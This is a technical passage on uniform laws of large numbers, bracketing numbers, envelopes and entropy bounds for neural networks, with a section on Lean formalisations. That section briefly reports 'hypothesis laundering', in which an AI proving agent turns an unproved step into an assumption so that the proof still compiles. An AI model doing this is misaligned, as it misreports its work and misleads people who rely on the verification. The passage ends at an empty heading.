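The supremum of uncountably many random variables need not be a random variable. Let $X$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, let $A$ be a nonmeasurable subset of $[0,1]$, and let the function class consist of the indicators of the single points of $A$. After one observation, the uniform deviation is 1 if $X_1$ lies in $A$ and 0 otherwise, so the probability that it equals 1 is undefined. The class still has finite bracketing numbers, because we can cut $[0,1]$ into finitely many intervals $I$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ and use the brackets $[0, 1_I]$.

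The theorem covers this class under a slightly weaker definition of convergence. Omelka defines a sequence as converging to zero "outer almost surely" if it is bounded above by a sequence of measurable random variables that tends to zero with probability one. The proof constructs such a sequence by taking the infimum of $D_n(1/m) + 1/m$ over $m$, which is measurable because it involves only countably many averages.

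Proofs based on covering numbers have more trouble with measurability than bracketing proofs do. They use symmetrisation, which compares the sample with a second, imaginary one and attaches random signs to the differences. This step changes the order of integration, which is not generally valid for outer expectations. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026) studies this step for Vapnik-Chervonenkis classes. Most classes used in practice have a countable subclass with the same supremum, which removes the difficulty. Wellner marks outer probabilities with asterisks and advises readers to ignore them on a first reading.

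### Finite brackets imply an integrable envelope

An envelope of a class is a function $F$ (no longer a distribution function) with $|f(x)| \le F(x)$ for every $f$ in the class and every $x$. It is integrable if $P F$ is finite. Many uniform laws require an integrable envelope, but the Blum-DeHardt theorem does not mention one, because its hypothesis already implies it. Take the $K$ brackets at $\varepsilon = 1$. A function between $l_j$ and $u_j$ is at most $|l_j| + |u_j|$ in absolute value, so

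$$F = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \big(|l_j| + |u_j|\big)$$

is an envelope for the whole class. It is a finite sum of integrable functions, so $P F$ is finite.

This argument requires the bracket endpoints to have finite norm. Without that requirement, the absolute-error losses $|x-t|$ would have finitely many narrow brackets even if $X$ had no finite mean. The theorem would then be false, because none of these losses would have a sample average that converges to a finite limit.

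The uniform law can hold without an integrable envelope. Omelka's example is the class of all constant functions. A constant's sample average always equals its expected value, so the uniform deviation is zero. But constants can be arbitrarily large, so the class has no finite envelope, and its bracketing numbers are infinite.

### The strong law implies an envelope for the centred class

The constants are the typical exception. Replace each $f$ by $f - P f$, which leaves every deviation unchanged. This turns the class of constants into the single function 0, which has an envelope. The same is true in general: if a class satisfies the strong uniform law, then

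$$G(x) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} |f(x) - P f|$$

is integrable. The proof isolates the effect of the newest data point. Write $\Delta_n$ for the uniform deviation and $g = f - P f$. Since $n P_n g = (n-1) P_{n-1} g + g(X_n)$,

$$\frac{|g(X_n)|}{n} \;\le\; |P_n g| + |P_{n-1} g| \;\le\; \Delta_n + \Delta_{n-1}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $f$, so it also bounds $G(X_n)/n$. If the strong law holds, then with probability one $G(X_n)/n$ tends to zero and $G(X_n) > n$ for only finitely many $n$.

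Now suppose that $P G$ were infinite. Assuming that $G$ is measurable, $\sum_{n \ge 1} \Pr(G(X_n) > n) \ge P G - 1$, so the sum would be infinite too. The events $G(X_n) > n$ are independent, so by the second Borel-Cantelli lemma, infinitely many of them would occur with probability one. This is a contradiction, so $P G$ is finite.

If the expected values $P f$ are also bounded, say by $c$, then $G + c$ is an integrable envelope for the original class. This explains why an integrable envelope appears in a theorem that Banerjee states for classes with $P|f|$ bounded and a measurability condition. Such a class satisfies the strong uniform law if and only if it has an integrable envelope and its covering numbers, measured on the sample, grow slowly enough with $n$.

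### What the envelope does in practice

An integrable envelope helps prove that bracketing numbers are finite when the functions are unbounded, because it reduces the problem to bounded functions. It does not limit how many different functions a class contains. The memorising class has the constant 1 as an envelope, and its bracketing numbers are still infinite.

Suppose that $F$ is an integrable envelope. For a cutoff $M$, set each function to zero wherever $F > M$, and suppose that these truncated functions have finitely many brackets $[l,u]$ of size $\varepsilon/2$. On the region where $F > M$, every original function lies between $-F$ and $F$. The brackets

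$$\big[\, l\,1\{F \le M\} - F\,1\{F > M\},\;\; u\,1\{F \le M\} + F\,1\{F > M\}\,\big]$$

therefore contain the original class. There are no more of them than before, and each has size at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2} + 2\,P\big(F\,1\{F > M\}\big).$$

Because $P F$ is finite, the last term falls to zero as $M$ grows, so we can choose $M$ to make it at most $\varepsilon/2$. If $P F$ were infinite, that term would be infinite for every $M$.

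The required $M$ depends on the tail of $F$. If $F$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, then $M = 8.3$ is enough at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If instead $\Pr(F > t) = t^{-1.1}$ for $t \ge 1$, the mean is 11, but $M$ must be about $3 \times 10^{36}$. The theorem gives the same guarantee in both cases.

For a loss bounded between 0 and 1, the constant 1 is an envelope and is always integrable. For the squared error $(y - \theta x)^2$ with $|\theta| \le 1$, the natural envelope is $(|x| + |y|)^2$, which is integrable exactly when $x$ and $y$ have finite second moments. Banerjee states the standard result that an integrable envelope makes every bracketing number finite if the parameter ranges over a compact set and the loss is continuous in the parameter for almost every data point. The next section proves this result.

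Covering-number proofs use the envelope in a similar way. Banerjee's proof truncates each function at $M$, which introduces an error of at most $2P(F\,1\{F>M\})$, and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the bounded remainder. These proofs must assume the envelope explicitly, because finite $L_1(P)$ covering numbers do not imply that one exists.

### A class that converges only in probability

The following class shows what goes wrong without an integrable envelope. Let $A_1, A_2, \dots$ be disjoint sets with probabilities $\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac18, \dots$, so that $P(A_k) = 2^{-k}$, and let

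$$f_k = \frac{2^k}{k}\, 1_{A_k}, \qquad P f_k = \frac{1}{k}.$$

We can think of $f_k$ as the loss of a model that is perfect except on a rare kind of input, where its error is huge. The models with the rarest failures have the smallest expected loss.

Each $f_k$ is bounded, so the ordinary strong law applies to it. The class also looks small in $L_1(P)$. At radius 0.01, the ball around 0 contains every $f_k$ with $k \ge 100$, so 100 balls cover the class. But the sets are disjoint, so the smallest envelope is $F = \sum_k f_k$, with

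$$P F = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k} = \infty.$$

No finite collection of brackets can cover this class. The functions $f_k$ have expected values $1/k$, which sum to infinity, so if finitely many brackets covered the class, the expected values of the functions in at least one bracket would also sum to infinity. The upper endpoint of that bracket would lie above all of these functions, so it would not be integrable.

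**The deviation tends to zero in probability.** Let $n$ be the sample size, let $m = \log_2 n$, and let $K$ be $m + \log_2 m$ rounded up to a whole number. Then $2^K$ lies between $nm$ and $2nm$.

- A data point falls in some $A_k$ with $k > K$ with probability $2^{-K}$. The probability that any of the $n$ points does so is at most $n 2^{-K} \le 1/m$. Otherwise $P_n f_k = 0$ for all $k > K$, and those functions deviate by $1/k < 1/K$.
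- For $k \le K$, the variance of $P_n f_k$ is at most $P f_k^2 / n = 2^k/(k^2 n)$. These bounds add up to at most $5 \cdot 2^K/(K^2 n) \le 10/m$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that any of these functions deviates by more than $\delta$ is at most $10/(m\delta^2)$.

For fixed $\delta$ both probabilities tend to zero as $n$ grows, so $\Delta_n \to 0$ in probability.

**With probability one, the deviation exceeds every constant infinitely often.** Fix a constant $C$. Since $P F$ is infinite, so is $P(F/C)$, and the probabilities $\Pr(F(X_n) > Cn)$ have an infinite sum. By the second Borel-Cantelli lemma, $F(X_n) > Cn$ for infinitely many $n$. For each such $n$, the point $X_n$ lies in some $A_k$ and by itself makes $P_n f_k > C$, while $P f_k \le 1$. Hence, for every $C$, $\Delta_n > C - 1$ infinitely often.

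The jumps become rarer slowly as the sample grows. In a sample of $2^{20}$ points, about a million, a single point in $A_{25}$ gives $f_{25}$ an average of $2^{25}/(25 \cdot 2^{20}) = 1.28$, although its expected value is 0.04. The probability that the sample contains a point in $A_{25}$ or a later set is about 6%. In a sample of $2^{40}$ points, about a trillion, the probability of a deviation above 1 is still about 3%. This probability falls roughly like $1/\log_2 n$, so the expected number of jumps over successive doublings of the sample grows without bound, like the harmonic series. After each jump, the average shrinks back as the sample grows.

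Removing most of the functions restores the strong law. If we keep only $f_1, f_2, f_4, f_8, \dots$, the envelope has mean $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$. For any $J$, a single bracket from 0 to the sum of the functions $f_{2^j}$ with $j \ge J$ has size $2^{1-J}$, and each of the other $J$ functions gets its own bracket. The bracketing numbers are therefore finite, so the theorem applies, even though the functions we kept are individually as extreme as those in the full class.

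If the envelope is integrable, convergence in probability implies convergence with probability one. Leaving out each data point in turn from a sample of $n+1$ gives $n+1$ averages of $f$, whose mean is $P_{n+1} f$. The deviation $\Delta_{n+1}$ is therefore at most the mean of the $n+1$ leave-one-out deviations, each of which has the same distribution as $\Delta_n$. This makes the sequence of deviations a reverse submartingale, a property Banerjee uses at the same point. Such a sequence converges with probability one if $\Delta_1$ has a finite mean, and an integrable envelope bounds that mean by $2 P F$. If the deviation also tends to zero in probability, its limit must be zero. In the counterexample, $\Delta_n \ge F(X_1)/n - 1$, so $\Delta_n$ has infinite mean for every $n$.

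### Machine-checked uniform laws

Since 2025 several groups have proved uniform laws in Lean, a proof assistant in which a small program checks every step of a proof. Most of this work builds on Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics. The results so far use covering numbers and bounded functions, and do not seem to include the bracketing theorem.

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, formalised a bound on the uniform deviation at a finite sample size. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_n$ of a class measures how well its members can match random signs attached to the data points. If every function is at most $b$ in absolute value, then

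$$\Pr\big(\Delta_n \ge 2\mathfrak{R}_n + \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\varepsilon^2 n}{2b^2}\Big).$$

They also formalised a version of Dudley's entropy integral, which bounds the complexity on a given sample by integrating the square root of the log covering number over all radii. The covering balls are measured on the sample, which avoids the failure described above for balls under $P$. The theorem requires $|f| \le b$, which is a constant envelope, so it does not cover an unbounded loss whose envelope is only integrable.

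Proving measurability took work. Mathlib covers the measurability of the supremum of countably many functions, so Sonoda and colleagues proved the countable case and then extended it to classes with a separable index set and functions continuous in the index. Threshold indicators do not meet the continuity condition because they jump as the threshold passes a data point. StatsMLlib, which merges this project with the one described next, also has a version for pointwise separable classes and a separate bound for threshold classifiers.

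In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) proved Dudley's integral bound for general sub-Gaussian processes, random functions whose increments have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, helped write their library of about 30,000 lines of Lean in about 500 hours of supervised work. The researchers caught three false target statements that the agent had missed in several rounds of its own review. One bounded the ratio $N(\varepsilon)/N(2\varepsilon)$ of covering numbers, assuming only that they are finite.

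Neither StatsMLlib's list of contents nor Zhang and colleagues' list of key results includes a bracketing theorem. FormalSLT covers only finite classes. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*, build on five theorems about limiting distributions and efficiency. They also warn of "hypothesis laundering", in which an AI agent that cannot prove a step adds it to the theorem's assumptions. The file still compiles, so anyone looking for a uniform law in such a library has to check that the law is a conclusion and not an assumption.

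*Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (Coretto, 2026) reports that Mathlib's only statistical component in February 2026 was a module on decision theory. Coretto's formal theorem that an estimator converges if it maximises a suitable criterion takes uniform convergence as a named hypothesis. Another of Coretto's formalisations shows that a standard proof of the asymptotic normality of maximum likelihood estimates needs more than the ordinary law of large numbers. The proof applies the law at a parameter value that depends on the data, but the ordinary law gives a different event of probability one for each fixed parameter, so it does not cover a random one. Of the 32 mathematical conditions in Coretto's five case studies, the one needed to fill this gap was the only one that the cited sources neither stated nor presupposed.

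*KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) presents software that uses AI agents and Lean to check the proofs in statistics papers. If a proof relies on a standard fact missing from its version of Mathlib, the software adds the fact as a named hypothesis and marks the result as conditionally verified. The bracketing theorem should be much easier to formalise than the results already in Lean, since its proof needs only the strong law (which Mathlib has), a maximum over finitely many endpoints, and a countable union of events. It is probably missing from Lean because formalisation work has favoured finite-sample bounds, which the theorem does not provide. Coretto adds that any claim about what Mathlib lacks "has a short lifespan".

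## Parametric classes and neural networks

For a fixed network architecture, each setting of the weights defines a function, so the functions form a parametric class $\{f_\theta : \theta \in \Theta\}$, where $\Theta$ is the set of allowed weight vectors. Under the conditions of the result Banerjee states, such a class has finite bracketing numbers. A Lipschitz bound on how fast $f_\theta(x)$ changes with $\theta$ also gives an explicit upper bound on these numbers.

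### The compactness lemma

Let $\Theta$ be a compact metric space (for a set of weight vectors, closed and bounded), let $\theta \mapsto f_\theta(x)$ be continuous for almost every $x$, and let $F$ be an integrable envelope of the class. Then

$$N_{[\,]}(\varepsilon, \mathcal{F}, L_1(P)) < \infty \qquad \text{for every } \varepsilon > 0.$$

Together with the Blum-DeHardt theorem, this gives the strong uniform law. Wellner (2001), in *Some Uniform Strong Laws of Large Numbers*, credits the uniform law under these conditions to Le Cam (1953). Shi, in *Some Useful Asymptotic Theory*, traces the method of proof to Jennrich's 1969 paper on nonlinear least squares. The version with bracketing numbers is Lemma 3.10 in van de Geer's book *Empirical Processes in M-estimation*.

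1. **Measure the oscillation.** For a parameter $\theta$ and a radius $\rho$, let $l_{\theta,\rho}(x)$ and $u_{\theta,\rho}(x)$ be the infimum and supremum of $f_{\theta'}(x)$ over all $\theta'$ within distance $\rho$ of $\theta$. Their difference $w_{\theta,\rho} = u_{\theta,\rho} - l_{\theta,\rho}$ is the oscillation of $f$ over the ball.

2. **Shrink the ball.** By continuity, $w_{\theta,\rho}(x) \to 0$ as $\rho \to 0$ for almost every $x$. The oscillation is never larger than $2F(x)$, which is integrable, so the dominated convergence theorem gives $P w_{\theta,\rho} \to 0$. Choose a radius $\rho(\theta)$ at which $P w_{\theta,\rho(\theta)} \le \varepsilon$.

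3. **Keep finitely many balls.** The open balls around all the parameters, with these radii, cover $\Theta$. Because $\Theta$ is compact, finitely many of them, around $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$, already cover it. Every $f_\theta$ then lies in one of the $K$ brackets $[\,l_{\theta_j,\rho(\theta_j)},\, u_{\theta_j,\rho(\theta_j)}]$. Each has size at most $\varepsilon$, and its endpoints are integrable because they are at most $F$ in absolute value.

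The infimum and supremum in step 1 are over uncountably many parameters, but both are measurable because continuity lets us replace the ball with a countable dense subset. Without continuity, measurability needs to be checked. Shi points out that Newey and McFadden's well-known econometric version of the result omits a measurability condition, and that the dominated convergence argument fails for outer expectations. Shi adds the condition and knows of no correct proof without it.

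Step 2 treats one $\theta$ at a time, so it only requires that, for each fixed $\theta$, the function $\theta' \mapsto f_{\theta'}(x)$ is continuous at $\theta$ with probability one. Shi attributes this weaker condition to Tauchen (1985). Threshold indicators $1\{x \le t\}$ satisfy it when $X$ has a continuous distribution, because the indicator jumps at $t$ only if $x = t$. For $X$ uniform on $[0,1]$, the oscillation over a ball of radius $\rho$ around $t$ is the indicator of an interval of length $2\rho$, so the proof needs about $1/\varepsilon$ brackets, which is essentially the best possible.

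The 0-1 loss of a linear classifier also qualifies. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 when $\theta \cdot x > 0$, and let $\theta$ range over vectors of length 1. A small change in $\theta$ changes the prediction at $x$ only if $\theta \cdot x$ is close to zero, and $\theta \cdot x = 0$ has probability zero if $x$ has a density.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If $X$ equals 0 with probability 0.3, every ball around the threshold $t = 0$ has oscillation at least 0.3, so the proof does not apply. Yet the class of thresholds has finite bracketing numbers under every distribution. The lemma also gives no bound on $K$, because the radii $\rho(\theta)$ depend on $P$ and can be arbitrarily small.

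### One parameter can be too many

Compactness of the parameter set cannot in general be weakened to boundedness. Shi's counterexample is $f_\theta(x) = x/\theta$ with $\theta$ in $(0,1]$, a bounded set that lacks the endpoint 0. The uniform deviation is infinite unless the sample mean equals the true mean. This class also has no integrable envelope, but the next example has the constant 1 as its envelope and still fails to satisfy the uniform law.

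Let $X$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and let $f_\theta(x) = \sin(x/\theta)$ for $\theta$ in $(0,1]$. Write $\omega = 1/\theta$ for the frequency. With probability one the sample points satisfy no linear relation with whole-number coefficients. Kronecker's theorem on simultaneous approximation then provides arbitrarily large frequencies at which $\omega X_1, \dots, \omega X_n$ are all as close as we like to $\pi/2$, up to multiples of $2\pi$. At such frequencies $P_n f_\theta$ is nearly 1, while

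$$P f_\theta = \frac{1 - \cos\omega}{\omega} \le \frac{2}{\omega}$$

is nearly 0. The uniform deviation is therefore at least 1 at every sample size, although the class has a single parameter and each function is smooth.

The missing endpoint causes the problem, since $\sin(x/\theta)$ has no continuous extension to $\theta = 0$. If the functions do extend continuously, the parameter set can be open or otherwise incomplete without causing a problem. *Generic uniform convergence and equicontinuity concepts for random functions* (Pötscher and Prucha, 1994) proves that any uniform convergence result on a totally bounded parameter space (one that finitely many balls of any given radius can cover) follows from a result on a compact space by extending the functions.

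### Counting brackets with a Lipschitz constant

Suppose that $\Theta$ lies in a ball of radius $R$ in $\mathbb{R}^p$, that each $f_\theta$ is integrable, and that

$$|f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta'}(x)| \le L(x)\,\|\theta - \theta'\| \qquad \text{for all } \theta, \theta' \in \Theta \text{ and all } x,$$

where $L(X)$ has a finite mean. Then

$$N_{[\,]}(\varepsilon, \mathcal{F}, L_1(P)) \;\le\; \left(1 + \frac{4R\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{\varepsilon}\right)^{p}.$$

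Duchi and Larsen (2019), in *Theory of Statistics*, prove the two halves of this bound. The first half covers the parameters. Choose as many points of $\Theta$ as possible that are all more than $r$ apart. Every other point of $\Theta$ is then within $r$ of one of them, because otherwise we could add it to the collection. The balls of radius $r/2$ around the chosen points are disjoint and lie inside a ball of radius $R + r/2$. Comparing volumes, the number of chosen points is at most

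$$\left(\frac{R + r/2}{r/2}\right)^{p} = \left(1 + \frac{2R}{r}\right)^{p}.$$

The second half turns each chosen point $\theta_j$ into the bracket $[f_{\theta_j} - rL,\; f_{\theta_j} + rL]$. If $\theta$ is within $r$ of $\theta_j$, the Lipschitz condition places $f_\theta$ inside this bracket, which has $L_1(P)$ size $2r\,\mathbb{E}[L]$. Setting $r = \varepsilon/(2\,\mathbb{E}[L])$ makes the size $\varepsilon$ and gives the formula. For brackets in $L_2(P)$, the same argument works with $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[L^2]}$ in place of $\mathbb{E}[L]$.

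The entropy depends on the radius, the Lipschitz constant and $\varepsilon$ through a logarithm, which is multiplied by the number of parameters. In the sine example, if the frequency is restricted to $1 \le \omega \le W$, the parameter interval has half-length less than $W/2$ and $L(x) = x$ has mean one half, so the bracketing number is at most $1 + W/\varepsilon$. This bound necessarily tends to infinity as $W$ grows.

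Pötscher and Prucha use a more general Lipschitz-type condition, which bounds the difference between the functions at $\theta$ and $\theta'$ by $L(x)\,h(\|\theta-\theta'\|)$, where $h(r)$ decreases to zero as $r$ does. Parameter balls of radius $r$ then give brackets of size $2h(r)\,\mathbb{E}[L]$. If $h(r) = \sqrt r$, brackets of size $\varepsilon$ require $r$ to shrink like $\varepsilon^2$, which roughly doubles the entropy for small $\varepsilon$ compared with the Lipschitz case $h(r) = r$.

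Lipschitz conditions also help with losses that score pairs of data points, such as the loss of a model that learns to place similar images close together. The terms in the average over all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs are not independent, but Shi, following Newey (1991), proves uniform convergence in probability on a compact parameter set if the Lipschitz constant has a finite mean over pairs and the loss is integrable at one parameter value. The proof uses stochastic equicontinuity, which means that at large $n$ the deviation is unlikely to change much between any two nearby parameters. On a bounded parameter set, uniform convergence in probability is equivalent to this property together with convergence at each parameter.

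### A two-layer ReLU network

Consider a network with one hidden layer,

$$f_\theta(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x) = a \cdot \sigma(Wx), \qquad \sigma(t) = \max(t, 0),$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU activation, applied to each hidden unit, and $W$ is the matrix with rows $w_j$. Suppose that the output weights satisfy $\|a\| \le A$ and the hidden weights satisfy $\|W\| \le B$, where $\|W\|$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

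Since $|\sigma(t)| \le |t|$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives $|f_\theta(x)| \le \|a\|\,\|Wx\| \le AB|x|$. The function $AB|x|$ is therefore an envelope, and it is integrable if $\mathbb{E}|x|$ is finite. For the Lipschitz constant, change the two layers one at a time:

$$|a\cdot\sigma(Wx) - a'\cdot\sigma(W'x)| \;\le\; |a\cdot(\sigma(Wx)-\sigma(W'x))| + |(a-a')\cdot\sigma(W'x)|$$
$$\le\; A\,\|W-W'\|\,|x| + B\,\|a-a'\|\,|x| \;\le\; \sqrt{A^2+B^2}\;|x|\;\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

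The second line uses the fact that $\sigma$ never increases distances, and then Cauchy-Schwarz again. The weight vector $\theta = (a, W)$ lies in a ball of radius $\sqrt{A^2+B^2}$, so the bracketing entropy is at most

$$p\,\log\!\left(1 + \frac{4(A^2+B^2)\,\mathbb{E}|x|}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

With 20 inputs and 50 hidden units, the network has $p = 50 \times 20 + 50 = 1{,}050$ weights. If $A = B = 5$ and $\mathbb{E}|x| = 1$, the entropy at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is at most $1{,}050 \times \log 2{,}001 \approx 7{,}980$, which corresponds to about $10^{3466}$ brackets. Roughly 70% of this bound comes from the factor $4(A^2+B^2)\,\mathbb{E}|x| = 200$, and 30% from $1/\varepsilon$.

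The count overstates the size of the class, because different weights can give the same function. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so $a_j\sigma(w_j\cdot x) = \pm\,\sigma(v_j\cdot x)$ with $v_j = |a_j|w_j$. Each hidden unit then needs 20 numbers and a sign. By Cauchy-Schwarz the lengths $\|v_j\|$ add up to at most $AB = 25$. If we measure the distance between two networks with the same signs by the sum of $\|v_j - v_j'\|$, the Lipschitz constant is just $|x|$. The volume argument works for any norm, so the entropy is at most

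$$1{,}000\,\log\!\left(1 + \frac{4 \times 25}{0.1}\right) + \log 51 \;\approx\; 6{,}910.$$

The last term counts the possible numbers of positive signs, from 0 to 50, because the order of the hidden units does not matter. This better description of the same functions saves 13%, but the number of weights still dominates.

### From predictions to losses

These brackets contain the network's outputs, but a generalisation guarantee concerns its losses. Suppose a loss $\ell(t,y)$ changes by at most $c$ times the change in the prediction $t$. If $f$ lies in the bracket $[l,u]$, then $\ell(f(x),y)$ lies between the smallest and largest values of $\ell(t,y)$ for $t$ between $l(x)$ and $u(x)$. These two values differ by at most $c\,(u(x)-l(x))$, so the same number of brackets covers the losses, each at most $c$ times as large. The absolute error has $c = 1$, so its entropy for the two-layer network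 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is also at most 7,980 if $y$ has a finite mean.

The squared loss has no such constant, because

$$|(y-s)^2 - (y-t)^2| = |s-t|\,|2y-s-t|$$

grows with the size of the outputs. For the two-layer network, the loss is Lipschitz in the weights with constant

$$2\,(|y| + AB|x|)\,\sqrt{A^2+B^2}\;|x|,$$

whose mean is finite if $|x|$ and $y$ have finite second moments. If $y$ has a finite second moment and $|x|$ does not, some networks in the class have infinite expected loss, so $\mathbb{E}|x|^2 < \infty$ is necessary as well. With $A = B = 5$, $|x| = 1$ and $|y| \le 1$, the entropy bound at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ rises from 7,980 to about 12,130. The loss itself can reach $26^2 = 676$, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is a much finer resolution relative to its range.

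Each loss in this table has finite bracketing numbers for the two-layer network with bounded weights if the moments in the last column are finite.

| Loss at prediction $t$ | Growth in $t$ | Moments that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error $\lvert y-t\rvert$ | linear | $\mathbb{E}\lvert x\rvert$, $\mathbb{E}\lvert y\rvert$ |
| Logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yt})$, $y = \pm 1$ | linear | $\mathbb{E}\lvert x\rvert$ |
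| Probit loss $-\log\Phi(yt)$, $y = \pm 1$, $\Phi$ the normal distribution function | quadratic | $\mathbb{E}\lvert x\rvert^2$ |
| Squared error $(y-t)^2$ | quadratic | $\mathbb{E}\lvert x\rvert^2$, $\mathbb{E}\lvert y\rvert^2$ |
| Exponential $e^{t}$ | exponential | $\mathbb{E}\,e^{AB\lvert x\rvert}$ |

The required moments can also depend on the range of the parameters. Shi's example is the regression model $y = \alpha x^\theta$ with squared error, $|\alpha| \le C$ and $0 \le \theta \le C$. The envelope of the losses contains the term $2C^2\max(|x|,1)^{2C}$, so allowing exponents up to 3 requires $x$ to have a finite sixth moment.

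Exponentials of networks arise when a network estimates how far apart two distributions are. Nilsson, Samaddar and colleagues (2024), in *REMEDI*, estimate the entropy of a data distribution by training a ReLU network $T$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_P[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^{T}],$$

where $Q$ is a simpler reference distribution. They need a uniform law for $T$ under $P$ and another for $e^T$ under $Q$. A ReLU network with bounded weights grows at most linearly in its input, so its envelope has the form $a + b|x|$ and a finite first moment is enough for $T$. For $e^T$ the envelope is $e^{a+b|x|}$, and Nilsson and colleagues assume that $Q$ has sub-Gaussian tails. Earlier work had assumed that the data lie in a bounded region, which excludes the Gaussian mixtures they use.

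An integrable envelope can be so large that the uniform law, though true, has no practical content. With $A = B = 5$ and a single standard normal input, the envelope $e^{25|x|}$ has mean about $10^{136}$. The class contains a function that equals $e^{25x}$ for positive $x$, and nearly all of its expected value comes from inputs near $x = 25$. No sample anyone could collect would contain such an input. In a sample of a million inputs, the largest is usually below 5, and the sample average then falls short of the expected value by a factor of more than $10^{80}$.

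The 0-1 loss is discontinuous, so small brackets for a network's output need not give small brackets for its errors. Suppose every hidden unit is inactive on a set of inputs with positive probability. The output there is 0, and an arbitrarily small change in the weights can flip the predicted label on the whole set, so the continuity condition of the compactness lemma fails at those weights. The next section covers this case with Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which needs no bound on the weights.

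### Combining classes

More complicated losses and models combine several learned functions. The main theorem of van der Vaart and Wellner, in *Preservation Theorems for Glivenko-Cantelli and Uniform Glivenko-Cantelli Classes*, concerns classes $\mathcal{F}_1, \dots, \mathcal{F}_k$ that are Glivenko-Cantelli for $P$ and a continuous function $\varphi$ of $k$ real variables. The class of all functions

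$$x \mapsto \varphi(f_1(x), \dots, f_k(x)), \qquad f_i \in \mathcal{F}_i,$$

is again Glivenko-Cantelli if it has an integrable envelope. Sums, products and maxima of learned functions are all of this form. Dudley had proved the case of one class and a monotone $\varphi$ that grows at most linearly.

Their proof discards the region where the functions are large and uses the uniform continuity of $\varphi$ on a bounded cube. Functions that are close on average over the sample then stay close on average after $\varphi$ is applied, so the covering numbers on the sample at most multiply. The theorem preserves the uniform law but does not bound the number of brackets. A similar argument gives such a bound.

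Suppose each $\mathcal{F}_i$ has finite bracketing numbers, and let $H$ be an integrable envelope of the combined class. Where all the functions are at most $M$ in absolute value, the endpoints of a combined bracket are the lowest and highest values of $\varphi$ over the box $[l_1(x),u_1(x)] \times \dots \times [l_k(x),u_k(x)]$, with each $l_i$ and $u_i$ trimmed to $[-M,M]$. By uniform continuity, these values differ by at most $g\big(\sum_i (u_i - l_i)\big)$, where $g$ is concave and tends to 0 at 0. By Jensen's inequality, the mean difference is at most $g\big(\sum_i P(u_i-l_i)\big)$, which is small if all the brackets are narrow. Elsewhere the endpoints $-H$ and $H$ suffice, as in the truncation argument of the previous section. The number of combined brackets is at most the product of the numbers for the separate classes.

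The theorem covers whole neural networks as a special case. Each weight can be treated as a constant function with a value in $[-C,C]$, and $\lceil 2C/\varepsilon \rceil$ brackets cover the class of these functions. Each input coordinate is a single known function. If the architecture is continuous, the network's output is a fixed continuous function of its weights and inputs, so the theorem gives the uniform law for any such network with bounded weights and an integrable envelope.

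Van der Vaart and Wellner also prove a result for inputs divided into countably many regions by a fixed rule, for instance one region for each hospital that supplies patient records. If the class has an integrable envelope $F$ and satisfies the uniform law on each region, it satisfies the law overall. The expected deviation on a region $S$ is at most $2P(F\,1_S)$, and these bounds have a finite sum, so the regions far down the list contribute little. The result does not cover a rule that the model learns, because the regions would then differ between functions in the class.

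### Depth and sparsity

The two-layer calculation extends to a ReLU network with $D$ weight matrices, each of norm at most $B$. Changing the matrix in one layer by $\Delta$ changes the output by at most $B^{D-1}|x|\,\|\Delta\|$, because each of the other layers multiplies a change by at most $B$. Adding up the layers gives the Lipschitz constant $\sqrt{D}\,B^{D-1}|x|$, and the weights lie in a ball of radius $\sqrt{D}\,B$. The entropy is therefore at most

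$$p\,\log\!\left(1 + \frac{4D\,B^{D}\,\mathbb{E}|x|}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with depth, which adds a term $D\log B$ per weight to the entropy bound. A network with 20 inputs, three hidden layers of 50 units and one output has 6,050 weights and $D = 4$. With $B = 5$ and $\mathbb{E}|x| = 1$, its entropy at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is at most about 69,700, or 11.5 per weight, compared with 7.6 for the two-layer network.

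If most weights are zero, the nonzero ones determine the entropy. Schmidt-Hieber's 2020 paper *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* contains the standard result. It covers networks on $[0,1]^{p_0}$ with $L$ hidden layers and layer widths $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_{L+1}$. All weights and biases lie between $-1$ and $1$, and at most $s$ of them are nonzero. With $V = (p_0+1)(p_1+1)\cdots(p_{L+1}+1)$, the covering number satisfies

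$$\log N(\delta, \mathcal{F}, \|\cdot\|_\infty) \;\le\; (s+1)\,\log\!\left(\frac{2(L+1)V^2}{\delta}\right).$$

One factor of $V$ comes from the Lipschitz bound, since changing every parameter by at most $\eta$ changes the output by at most $\eta(L+1)V$. The other comes from choosing which parameters are nonzero, since the network has at most $V$ parameters and so at most $V^s$ ways to choose $s$ of them. As with any sup-norm cover, the bracketing entropy at $\varepsilon$ is at most the covering bound at $\delta = \varepsilon/2$.

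A network with 20 inputs and three hidden layers of 50 units, now with biases, has 6,200 parameters and $V \approx 5.6$ million. If 500 parameters are nonzero, the entropy at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is at most about 18,100, compared with a bound of about 224,000 if all may be nonzero. The bound does not depend on which parameters are zero, so it still holds when training on the data determines them.

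### Random weights, splines and attention

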